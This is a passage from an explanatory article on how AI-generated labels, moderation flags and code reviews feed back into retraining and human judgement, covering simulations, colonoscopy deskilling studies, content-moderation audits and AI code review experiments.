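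Taori and Hashimoto also explain how a good model can introduce bias. For example, two thirds of the female healthcare workers photographed in a dataset might be nurses and the rest doctors, with nothing in the photographs to show which is which. A model that always picks the most likely label will label them all as nurses. If its labels make up half of the next dataset, the share labeled as nurses rises from 67 to 83 percent.

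A model that instead labeled a random two thirds of the women as nurses would keep the proportion at 67 percent, but it would be right in 56 percent of cases instead of 67. Few hospitals would accept diagnoses chosen this way, so anyone running a pipeline that uses the most likely answer has to expect some bias on uncertain cases.

The researchers tested their theory by training real models in simulated loops. In each experiment, the program added the models' labels to the training data without human review. The results varied widely.

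In one simulation, half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which 80 percent of the new labels came from the model, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Its accuracy had improved by 1.6 percent because the training set had grown from 50,000 to 500,000 images. Developers who refused to retrain would have avoided a small bias but ended up with a less accurate model.

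Keeping the original 50,000 labels in the training set also slowed the loop. According to the round-by-round version of the formula, the multiplier had reached only about 2.5 after 90 rounds, half its eventual limit.

Gender bias grew much more in the imSitu photographs. The researchers chose activities with mostly "female" labels, averaging 70 percent. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97 percent as female. But the first model, trained only on human labels, already labelled 90 percent as female, so the feedback added 7 of the 27 points. Activities with mostly male labels moved in the opposite direction, so a check of the overall balance between men and women could have missed both changes.

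The last simulation used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences. With a method that searches for the most likely text, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7, compared with 0.1 in the human text. This exceeded the formula's limit because the method did not meet the conditions of the proof. With a method that samples from the model's probabilities, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

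Feedback can also exaggerate a bias that people might welcome. About 23 percent of the human completions were toxic, compared with 14.5 percent of the first model's. With the search method, the share fell to 11.5 percent in later models. Their output was less toxic than the human writing they had learned from, which also made it a less accurate record of how those people wrote.

### Predictions that change the patient's record

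In medicine, a prediction can change what happens to the patient as well as how someone labels the case. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. Doctors switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies. A later model then learns from a record that supports the wrong prediction.

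The researchers simulated this with about 31,000 hospital records, updating a model once a year to predict death within 48 hours. Most of their simulations used the worst case, in which every false alarm is recorded as a death. When the first model raised false alarms for 20 percent of the patients who would have survived, a complex neural network deteriorated much faster than a simple statistical model. The complex network had performed better with correct labels and enough data, but its flexibility let it learn the false labels more closely.

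In a simulation that predicted people's income, frequent updates did no noticeable extra harm if the developers kept all the earlier data. Frequent updates did much more harm if the developers trained only on a recent window, because the labels from before the AI's arrival eventually dropped out of the training data.

Human correction helped more than Adam and colleagues expected. They compared two models. The first had a false alarm rate of 20 percent, and humans corrected half of its errors. The second had a rate of 10 percent, and all of its errors became labels. Both initially corrupted about the same number of labels, but the first held up considerably better over repeated retraining. Humans had corrected a random half of its errors, while the second model, which was stricter, had removed only the borderline ones.

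Real reviewers probably won't match this, because they don't correct errors at random. If the cases that confuse the AI also confuse the reviewer, the remaining errors will form a pattern that the next model can learn. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research finding that errors in pre-annotated data were more systematic than the errors people made on their own.

Such errors are also hard to find afterwards. Adam and colleagues tested several methods for detecting wrong labels, and on a credit-risk dataset none identified the labels the model had corrupted better than chance. Silent deployment can't reveal the problem in advance either, because nobody acts on the hidden predictions.

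A correct prediction can cause the opposite error. If an alarm leads doctors to save a patient, the record shows a patient who looked ill and recovered, and a model retrained on that record may rate similar patients as low risk. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) showed mathematically that updating a risk score that already guides treatment can make its predictions stop matching patients' real risks.

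Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, estimated how large the effect might be for CHARTwatch, which St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since 2020 to warn staff that a patient on a medical ward may deteriorate. The researchers followed 100 consecutive alerts through surveys and patient charts. Clinicians said they had expected 36, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Their agreement was associated with what they did next.

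The team then simulated retraining with values based on this live use. In the scenario closest to CHARTwatch, alerts prevented about 10 percent of the deteriorations they predicted. If a model predicts 70 out of 100 deteriorations and staff prevent a tenth of those, 7 never enter the record. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2 percent, but the changes added up.

Colacci and colleagues found that removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate may help. But this also removes the genuine false alarms, which are examples the model needs in order to improve.

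The strongest evidence from a deployed system comes from Zillow, an American property website that values houses automatically. A 2020 analysis by Malik, cited by Adam and colleagues, found that these valuations amplified errors in house prices, particularly by inflating prices after an overestimate. If buyers and sellers use a valuation as a guide, the resulting sale can seem to confirm it.

Feedback loops occur in real markets, but the figures for repeated retraining, including those for CHARTwatch, come from simulations. None of these simulations reproduces a typical review pipeline. In Taori and Hashimoto's study, the models' labels went directly into the data, and in Adam and colleagues' study, corrections happened at random. Reviewers in a real pipeline correct some errors and accept others, depending on the case and on what the AI has shown them.

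### Do people get worse at working alone?

The retraining model above also assumes that *h* stays fixed, meaning that people judge as well as ever when they work without the AI. Most of the evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, where AI draws a box around possible polyps during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the Polish study, reports the fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent among 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

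After the four clinics introduced AI, a system switched it on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from before the change with 648 from later days when the AI was off. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations. That was also below the original 28.4 percent, though the difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have become less skilled, with the AI making up about half of the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, with the AI helping about as much as usual.

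The patients may well have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the clinics had room for more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 before the AI's introduction to 1,382 afterwards. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) warns that the statistical adjustment probably didn't remove every difference between the groups. She also notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for polyps. If they had begun to hurry, they might have found fewer adenomas even without losing any skill.

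The clinics that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, which could mean that unusually high rates were returning to normal. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so any loss of skill mainly affected less dangerous growths.

If the loss was real, it could also distort trials of the AI. Detection was 2.9 points higher with the AI on than with it off, which makes the AI look useful, but both rates were lower than before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI for this reason. Zhou replies that this claim is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had previously used AI.

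Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the study in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who relies on AI to spot polyps might spend more time exposing every part of the bowel, or deciding which growths matter. They argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether doctors had improved at anything else. Even if the doctors had improved at other tasks, a doctor who has handed over the search for polyps is no longer a second check on that search. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed the study to generate hypotheses and that it cannot settle the matter.

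A later trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

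| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors' third-phase patients were older and differed in other ways. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers found almost no difference between the first and last phases. But an average of about 17 months separated those phases for this group, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

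For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a small rise. They gained nothing from the AI while using it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The Norwegian measure also excludes small polyps, some of which may have accounted for the fall in Poland.

Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. Even a temporary loss would be a problem for a review pipeline, where readers usually do blind reads between cases they read with AI.

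A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues fits this explanation less well. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. In those without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, while the others did not change significantly. The study was not randomised, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. Overall, the evidence makes a large, lasting loss of skill look unlikely among experienced doctors, but a smaller loss, or one that occurs while they use AI regularly, remains possible.

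### When people's own standards move

People might also keep their skills but adopt the AI's bias. Beck and colleagues cite experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2024), who found that interacting with a biased AI can amplify people's biases more than interacting with other people does. They also cite S. Wu and colleagues, who found that working with AI left people less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone. Neither finding shows how people's judgement would change over years of ordinary work, but a lasting shift would significantly alter the retraining loop.

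In the earlier example, the AI's flagging rate settled at 40 percent because people's unaided rate stayed at 30 percent. Suppose that people's unaided rate instead moves a tenth of the way towards the AI's rate between rounds of training. With the same weight of 0.8 and a training bias of 2 points, the AI's rate no longer settles. After ten rounds, people's unaided rate is about 35 percent and the AI's is about 42 percent. Both then rise by roughly two thirds of a point each round.

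An audit that compared the AI with unaided readers would find a gap of less than 7 points, smaller than the 10 points in the original example, even though the AI is now further from where people started. If people labeled a quarter of the items blind, the rise would slow to 0.4 points a round but not stop, because the blind readers' own judgments would have shifted too.

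## When the AI chooses what humans review: content moderation

In the pipelines described so far, a person usually looks at every item. A large social network has too many posts for that, so software screens them and people review only the small share that the software or other users flag. The company treats those reviews as its record of what breaks the rules. The AI therefore shapes the human labels before any moderator has formed an opinion, because it helps determine which posts moderators review.

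### From policy text to the next classifier

A moderation pipeline starts with a written policy. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional arrangement, in which annotators apply the policy to a large set of examples and engineers train a classifier on their labels. A newer approach puts the policy text into a language model's prompt, so changing the policy requires a new prompt instead of a new dataset. Engineers still need human labels to check that the model applies the policy as its writers intended.

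The AI then gives each post a score or a verdict. The company's thresholds determine whether the post stays up, comes down or joins a queue for human review. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) says that posts reach that queue through the enforcement systems and users' reports, and that the reviewers' labels are crucial for training the enforcement models. After a decision, the person who posted can appeal, and quality auditors recheck a sample of the reviewers' work.

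TikTok's paper *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the company produces labels. A large model labels videos, and TikTok uses the labels to train the smaller models that moderate the platform and to measure how common violations are. For simple rules, such as the one on clickbait, TikTok accepts the large model's label whenever the model is confident. A person labels the remaining videos, and a second person breaks any tie. For more subjective rules, the model and a person both label every video, and another person settles their disagreements. This resembles the independent verification that census offices used. TikTok doesn't add a second AI labeller because it would mostly repeat the first one's answers.

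The next model can therefore learn from AI labels that nobody checked, from human labels, and from corrections made after appeals. Auditors sample the accepted AI labels at the same rate as human ones, but Chen and colleagues don't give the rate. They report that the system cut human labelling by 27 to 85 percent, depending on the rule, with no loss of quality compared with human labelling alone. For sexually suggestive content, human labelling had an F1 score of only 0.73.

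Meta also announced in March 2026 that it would cut back on outside moderators (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). Language models have since taken over half of its human review requests, according to Financial Times reporting cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta says people will still handle the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

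Outsiders can check few of these systems. In *CoPE*, a paper about a small moderation model, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) note that platforms rarely release their internal test sets or the data behind their thresholds. Pinterest keeps its violation rates for sensitive policies confidential. Bluesky, a smaller network, publishes a log of its moderation labels but not its exact method for assigning them.

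### The violations that nobody labels

*Selective labelling* occurs when people label only the items that an earlier step picked out, so items the AI misses are never labelled. It is an instance of what statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child maltreatment hotline, where researchers learn the outcome of a call only if a worker screens it in. In the paper's simulations, models trained on outcomes selected this way performed worse than models trained on complete outcomes.

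Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. The AI flags 1,000 posts, and moderators review every flagged post without making a mistake.

| | Break the rules | Follow the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged, so never reviewed | 300 | 98,700 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The AI's precision is 70 percent, since 700 of the 1,000 posts it flagged break the rules. Its recall is also 70 percent, since it flagged 700 of the 1,000 rule-breaking posts. The company can calculate the precision exactly from the moderators' decisions, but it can't calculate the recall from them. Its review records would look the same if the AI had missed 3,000 violations instead of 300.

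This problem differs from anchoring because nothing sways these moderators. The human check still fails on every violation the AI missed and succeeds on every one the AI caught, which gives a coherence index of 1, the highest possible. Hiding the AI's scores from moderators would prevent anchoring but wouldn't bring any of the 300 missed posts into the queue. Showing moderators a random selection of posts with the AI's verdicts attached would bring some in, but they might then defer to the verdicts.

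Better moderators can't fix the training data either. Suppose the 700 posts the AI caught contain well-known slurs, while the 300 it missed use a new coded phrase. The next classifier is trained on 700 examples of the slurs and none of the phrase. If the developers treat unflagged posts as harmless, the classifier also learns to ignore the phrase, much as the retrained pathology model learned to ignore the smaller tumour.

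MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* reports Meta's claim that its newer AI caught 5,000 scam attempts a day "that no existing review team had caught before". The earlier teams' review records could not have contained those scams, and the count doesn't show how many the new system still misses.

Bluesky's public log allows a more direct test. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 random posts from 2025 and judged 27 of them unsafe under Bluesky's policies. Bluesky had labelled six of the 27, a recall of 22 percent. With so few unsafe posts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 42 percent. In a separate sample of posts that Bluesky had labelled, the researchers agreed that 84 percent were unsafe, so a company that checked only the posts it had labelled would have concluded that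 its system was fairly accurate.

Most of the misses were in categories where Bluesky depends on people. It labels most sexual and graphic images automatically, within seconds, and it caught six of the ten unsafe posts of this type. It caught none of the other 17, which were in categories such as rudeness and threats, where moderators usually see a post only if someone reports it or the system flags it. Some of the 17 are debatable, because the researchers judged replies without seeing the conversation. The researchers also rejected about half of Bluesky's "rude" labels.

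Singh and colleagues then examined why the automated system misses images. Bluesky passes each image to a commercial classifier and uses fixed rules to turn the resulting scores into labels. The researchers found 36 unsafe images among unlabelled ones that closely resembled labelled images. In 22 cases, a relevant score was fairly high but below the threshold. In the other 14, the classifier gave high scores to features that none of the rules used. Lowering the thresholds would catch some of the 22 images but none of the 14.

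### Why an honest audit is expensive

To estimate recall, a platform has to check posts that the AI did not flag. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of moderation queues, describes validating classifiers by sending reviewers a sample of the content that the classifiers flagged, which measures only precision.

In the example, about 0.3 percent of the 99,000 unflagged posts break the rules, so a random audit of 2,000 of them would find about six violations. Scaling up gives the correct estimate of roughly 300 misses, but finding six is also consistent with a true number anywhere from about 110 to 645. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 52 to 87 percent. Narrowing that range to between 65 and 75 percent would require reviewing nearly 20,000 unflagged posts, nearly all of them harmless, which is almost twenty times the number in the ordinary queue.

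Audits are even less reliable when violations are rarer. If only 100 of the 100,000 posts broke the rules and the AI caught 70, an audit of 2,000 unflagged posts would find no violations more than half the time. A company might mistake that result for evidence that it had missed nothing.

Auditors' mistakes also matter more when violations are rare. If reviewers wrongly flag one in 1,000 harmless posts, the audit will report about eight violations instead of six, and estimated recall will fall from 70 to 64 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), which describes Pinterest's audits, gives a more extreme example. When one item in 1,000 breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless items, about half of the violations it reports are false.

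This effect is hard to see in a test set with many violations. TikTok tested its AI agent for labelling sexually suggestive videos on a set in which about half broke the rule. The agent's precision was 88 percent and its recall 68 percent, and it wrongly flagged about 9 percent of the acceptable videos. If only one video in 100 broke the rule and those error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 7 percent. The real figure may be higher, because acceptable videos in a test set may be harder to judge than ordinary ones.

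Replacing human auditors with a language model saves money but can add many false alarms. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), the model Haiku rated more than 1.2 million comments from news sites. It flagged 65 percent of the comments that the human reference labels marked as toxic and 19 percent of the rest. At that false alarm rate, an audit of 2,000 unflagged posts would flag about 375 harmless posts along with the few real violations. The ratings reflected Haiku's own standard of toxicity, though, and a company can adjust a model to flag less.

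Pinterest chooses prompts that keep false alarms low and sends a random part of the model's work to human reviewers. It also saves effort by sampling unevenly. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models, but every item in the pool has some chance. Analysts then correct for the uneven selection, so an item with a one in 100 chance counts as 100 items. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

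The risk score affects which items people and models are likely to check, but the correction stops it from biasing the estimate. If the score wrongly rates a violation as safe, that violation will seldom enter the sample but will count heavily when it does, making the estimate less precise. Even with this method, Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of these policies to detect week-to-week changes of around 5 or 6 percent.

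### What appeals and user reports add

Appeals and reports come from people outside the company, who have often never seen the AI's score. They cover different posts:

| Source of labels | Posts it covers | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Review of flagged posts | Those the AI picked out | False alarms |
| Appeals | Those the company acted on and whose authors objected | False alarms |
| User reports | Those that someone saw and objected to | Some misses |
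| Random audit | Any post | Both |

Appeals can supply information that the AI lacks. Bluesky's classifier often mistook drawings and other figurative art for real sexual images. Singh and colleagues found that a separate label for sexual art usually arrived days after the post, and according to Bluesky's report for 2024, moderators mostly applied it when artists appealed. But nobody appeals because a platform left their post alone, so if the next model received corrections only from appeals, it would learn from false alarms but not from misses.

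Ordinary users bring missed violations into the queue mainly by reporting them. However, Dobi and colleagues point out that people don't report harmful content they went looking for, and that many other harms go unreported. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations was only weakly correlated with the number of confirmed reports. It is also hard to estimate the AI's misses from the overlap between what it finds and what users report, as in the conference example earlier. A post that the AI removes within seconds will rarely attract a report, so the platform can't tell whether users would have caught it too.

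Readers could easily mistake one common statistic for recall, the share of all violations that the AI catches. *QUEST* cites about 95 percent as the share of hate speech that a platform found "proactively", before users reported it. In the earlier example, suppose users report 37 of the 300 violations that the AI missed. The platform now knows of 737 violations, and the AI found 700 of them first, which is 95 percent. Yet the AI caught only 70 percent of all 1,000 violations, and nobody at the company knows about 263 of them.

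### What moderators do with the AI's output

Researchers have tested several kinds of AI help for moderators, mostly to see whether it makes the work faster or less distressing. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) found that professional moderators worked faster when posts came with tags explaining the problem, but not when they came with a general policy statement. Faster work is welcome if moderators still read each post carefully, but it could also mean that they are relying on the tags.

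*HateBuffer* (2025) tested software that hides the target of a hateful comment or rewrites its offensive words before the moderator reads it. Accuracy and recall did not differ significantly between the groups, although the people who could reveal the original text had the highest recall. This suggests that moderators can often work from a softened version, but it doesn't rule out a small loss in either measure. Rewriting a post also influences the moderator more than showing a score does, since an error in the rewriting could remove evidence the moderator needs.

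Sending people the cases on which an AI is unsure has a further weakness, because moderators may find many of those cases difficult too. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) had 1,854 American adults and six AI models compare pairs of posts and choose which was more likely to break a content policy. People and models tended to find the same choices hard. This way of selecting cases also leaves out the AI's confident mistakes.

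### When moderators disagree about the rule

The worked example assumed that exactly 1,000 posts broke the rules, but for many rules the number depends on who is judging. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two audits of large Reddit communities in which moderators looked again at old comments. Their judgements differed from the original decisions 26 percent of the time in one audit and 28 percent in the other.

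Large platforms mostly treat such differences as mistakes. Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that companies give frontline reviewers black-and-white rules that leave them little discretion, because users and classifiers both need consistent decisions. Consistency is a reasonable aim, particularly when someone's post is removed while a similar one stays up, but disagreement can also show that a rule is unclear. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), OpenAI's account of its moderation classifier, warns that taking a simple majority vote among annotators can mute the opinions of marginalised people.

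As with other assisted labels, an AI's verdict can hide this disagreement. Suppose 60 percent of moderators would delete a certain kind of joke and 40 percent would keep it. Two moderators working separately would disagree on 48 percent of such jokes. If the AI recommends deletion, and moderators accept its advice without thinking half the time and judge for themselves otherwise, 80 percent of decisions will be deletions and two moderators will disagree on only 32 percent of the jokes. The rule would seem to the policy team to be working better, so they would have less reason to discuss it.

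*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures how often labellers agree with one another and how often they match a "golden set" labelled by specialists. Low agreement suggests an unclear policy or poor training, while high agreement with low accuracy suggests that the labellers are making the same mistake. Candidates for the golden set come partly from user reports and partly from the prevalence samples, so the specialists also see content that the enforcement models didn't flag.

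Koshy and colleagues designed Venire, an add-on for Reddit's moderation queue, to reveal disagreements among moderators. It lets a panel of several moderators vote on a difficult case, and none of them can see the others' votes until they have cast their own. Panels for every post would take too much of the volunteers' time, so a model trained on past decisions predicts how each moderator would vote and recommends cases for a panel.

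In a simulation with a large set of comments rated for toxicity, sending about 30 percent of cases to panels made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. With a smaller set of comments and a real Reddit rule, it took about 60 percent. The most effective method chose cases where the first reviewer's decision differed from the model's prediction of the majority decision. Choosing the most divisive cases did little to improve consistency, since a small panel drawn from an evenly split team can decide either way.

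But Venire does not fully separate its voters. It hides colleagues' actual votes, but a moderator can open a chart of how the model expects those colleagues to vote. In a trial with six moderators, three said that the predictions did not change their view of whether to remove a comment. Another said that when they were unsure and the model was confident, they would "probably just go with what the model predicts". Four also treated their agreement with the model as a reason not to call a panel. This is another case of selective labelling, because disagreements among moderators may never reach a vote if the model fails to predict them.

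*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote, that handles contested rules by storing precedents. The software compares each new post with a library of up to 40,000 labelled cases and labels the post by a vote among the most similar ones. If no case is similar enough, it sends the post to a person. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases instead of retraining the model. In a test on posts about conflict between men and women, a policy revision changed the correct label for 10,000 of 50,000 posts, although their text stayed the same.

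Twenty senior moderators labelled the library's first cases in five rounds. In each round, a random 10 percent of the labels went through double-blind review, and the moderators had to redo a batch unless agreement exceeded 95 percent. Later cases come from the system's own moderation logs. Moderators check a sample of each batch, and the batch can join the library if they agree with at least 95 percent of the recorded labels.

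Lu and colleagues do not describe this later check as blind. If moderators see the recorded labels and let half of the errors pass, as the clerks in Sweden did, a batch with 10 percent of its labels wrong would qualify. The wrong cases could then be counted as votes when similar posts are labeled, and those labels enter the logs too. The blind check on the first cases is much stronger. Redoing labels until moderators agree produces a consistent library, but when the rule is contested, it also erases the record of which posts they disagreed about unless someone keeps the original answers.

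## Code review when AI writes the code and comments on it

In software development, AI often writes the code as well as reviewing it, whereas in pathology and content moderation it judges items that it didn't produce. An agent writes a change to a program, an AI reviewer comments on it, and a person reads the code and the comments before approving the change.

### How one mistake reaches the person who approves it

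Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders of £50 or more. A coding agent misreads the request and writes code that gives free delivery only above £50, so a customer who spends exactly £50 is charged for delivery. The agent also writes the tests, including one that passes only if a £50 order is charged for delivery, and describes the change as free delivery on orders over £50. Programmers call the code, tests and description together a *pull request*, a proposal to merge a change into the main program.

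An AI reviewer reads the pull request and suggests a clearer name for a variable. The person who must approve it sees code, tests, a description and comments that all agree with each other, and only the shop's original request contradicts them.

| Step | What the reader can usually see |
|---|---|
| Agent writes the code | The request |
| Agent writes the tests | The request and its own code |
| Agent writes the description | The request, the code and the tests |
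| AI reviewer comments | The code, the tests and the description, sometimes the request |
| Agent revises the code | All of the above and the AI reviewer's comments |
| Person approves | All of the above and the test results |

At every step after the first, the reader sees earlier output, so the later checks resemble dependent verification. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a pipeline of several agents and gives an example of how an error could spread through it. One agent links a small change to the wrong issue, and the programmer approves the link without checking it. Another agent then summarises the change in light of that issue, and a third assigns reviewers with the wrong expertise.

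In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47 percent said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...*, reports that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The figure doesn't show whether the reviewing agent starts afresh or continues the conversation in which it wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that public records on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, also reveal little about which products and model versions wrote and reviewed each change, and calls for tools to record this.

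In the same survey, 82 percent of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58 percent said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. In the delivery example, passing the tests wouldn't reveal the agent's mistake, because the tests contain it too.

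### What developers did with an AI's comments

The main controlled experiment on AI comments is by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. Developers did a third of the reviews without a prior review and a third starting from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a review that the researchers had written to name every planted issue and presented as AI output.

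| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines of code commented on, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |

On average, developers kept 89 percent of the issues GPT-4 had raised. Their reviews became longer, but the additions were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and gave the planted issues an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's other findings 1.6. The AI reviews saved no time, because developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. (The differences in time were not statistically significant.)

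GPT-4's reviews identified 42 percent of the planted issues on average. Developers working alone found half. If developers given GPT-4's reviews had kept its findings and found half of the remaining issues, they would have found about 71 percent in total, but they found only 50 percent. Either they searched less once they had GPT-4's list, or GPT-4 had mostly found issues they would have found anyway.

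Reviewers seem to have searched the code less when they had GPT-4's review. Each reviewer commented on about as many lines as without it, but different reviewers commented on more of the same lines. When a team requires two human approvals, two reviewers who start from the same AI comments are therefore likely to overlook the same parts of the program.

Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, found little overlap between human and AI review comments when neither side saw the other's. They had GPT-4 Turbo review code from 179 pull requests on which people had made 447 useful comments. The model made the same suggestion in only 10 percent of cases, but about 40 percent of a sample of its other comments were worthwhile. Two people might also rarely make the same suggestion, so the 10 percent doesn't show that an AI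 is more independent than a second colleague.

The 2024 experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit or harm. Its regression is compatible with GPT-4's review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted issue. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model would miss fewer issues. The complete reviews give some idea of what a better model would do. Developers kept nearly everything in them and still saved no time. But those reviews contained no false comments, so the experiment doesn't show whether developers would have caught any.

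Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a benchmark of AI code reviewers published in October 2026, still relies on the original experiment as evidence against trusting AI reviews too much.

Two later studies examined related questions but did not measure missed defects. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 practitioners reviewed human-written code, parts of which were falsely labelled as AI-generated. They looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60 percent in more complex code, but their eye movements suggested that they read no more thoroughly. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of a Swedish company tried two versions of an assistant, one that commented before they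 started reviewing and one that answered only when asked. Most preferred to have the comments first, especially on large or unfamiliar changes, although the researchers had designed the on-demand version partly to avoid the narrowing of attention that Tufano and colleagues found.

### How many votes do several AI reviewers provide?

A company could also run several AI reviewers separately and hide their comments from one another. This prevents one from copying another, but they may still make the same mistakes. If *n* reviewers vote and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the *effective number of votes* is:

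n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging votes cancels out much of their random error if the votes are independent, but less if they are correlated. The effective number is the number of independent votes that would give an equally reliable average.

| Reviewers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
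| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Any number | No limit | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The bottom row is 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand reviewers would count as no more than 2.5 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they count as one. *Pramana* (2026), a study of automated checking, ran the same model three times at the setting that removes most randomness from its answers and got three identical verdicts.

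*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Their majority answer was right 72.0 percent of the time, against 71.8 percent for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

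Shared difficulty could explain such a result, as with the two radiologists who find the same cancers hard. Kohli tested this by simulating judges that erred independently within groups of easy, medium and hard items, with difficulty measured by how much people disagreed. The simulated majority was right about 94 percent of the time, and difficulty explained only 7 percent of the gap between that and the real panel. But the items that divide people aren't necessarily the ones that are hard for models, so this measure could still miss a difficulty the models share. The models also shared a tendency to report contradictions where people saw none.

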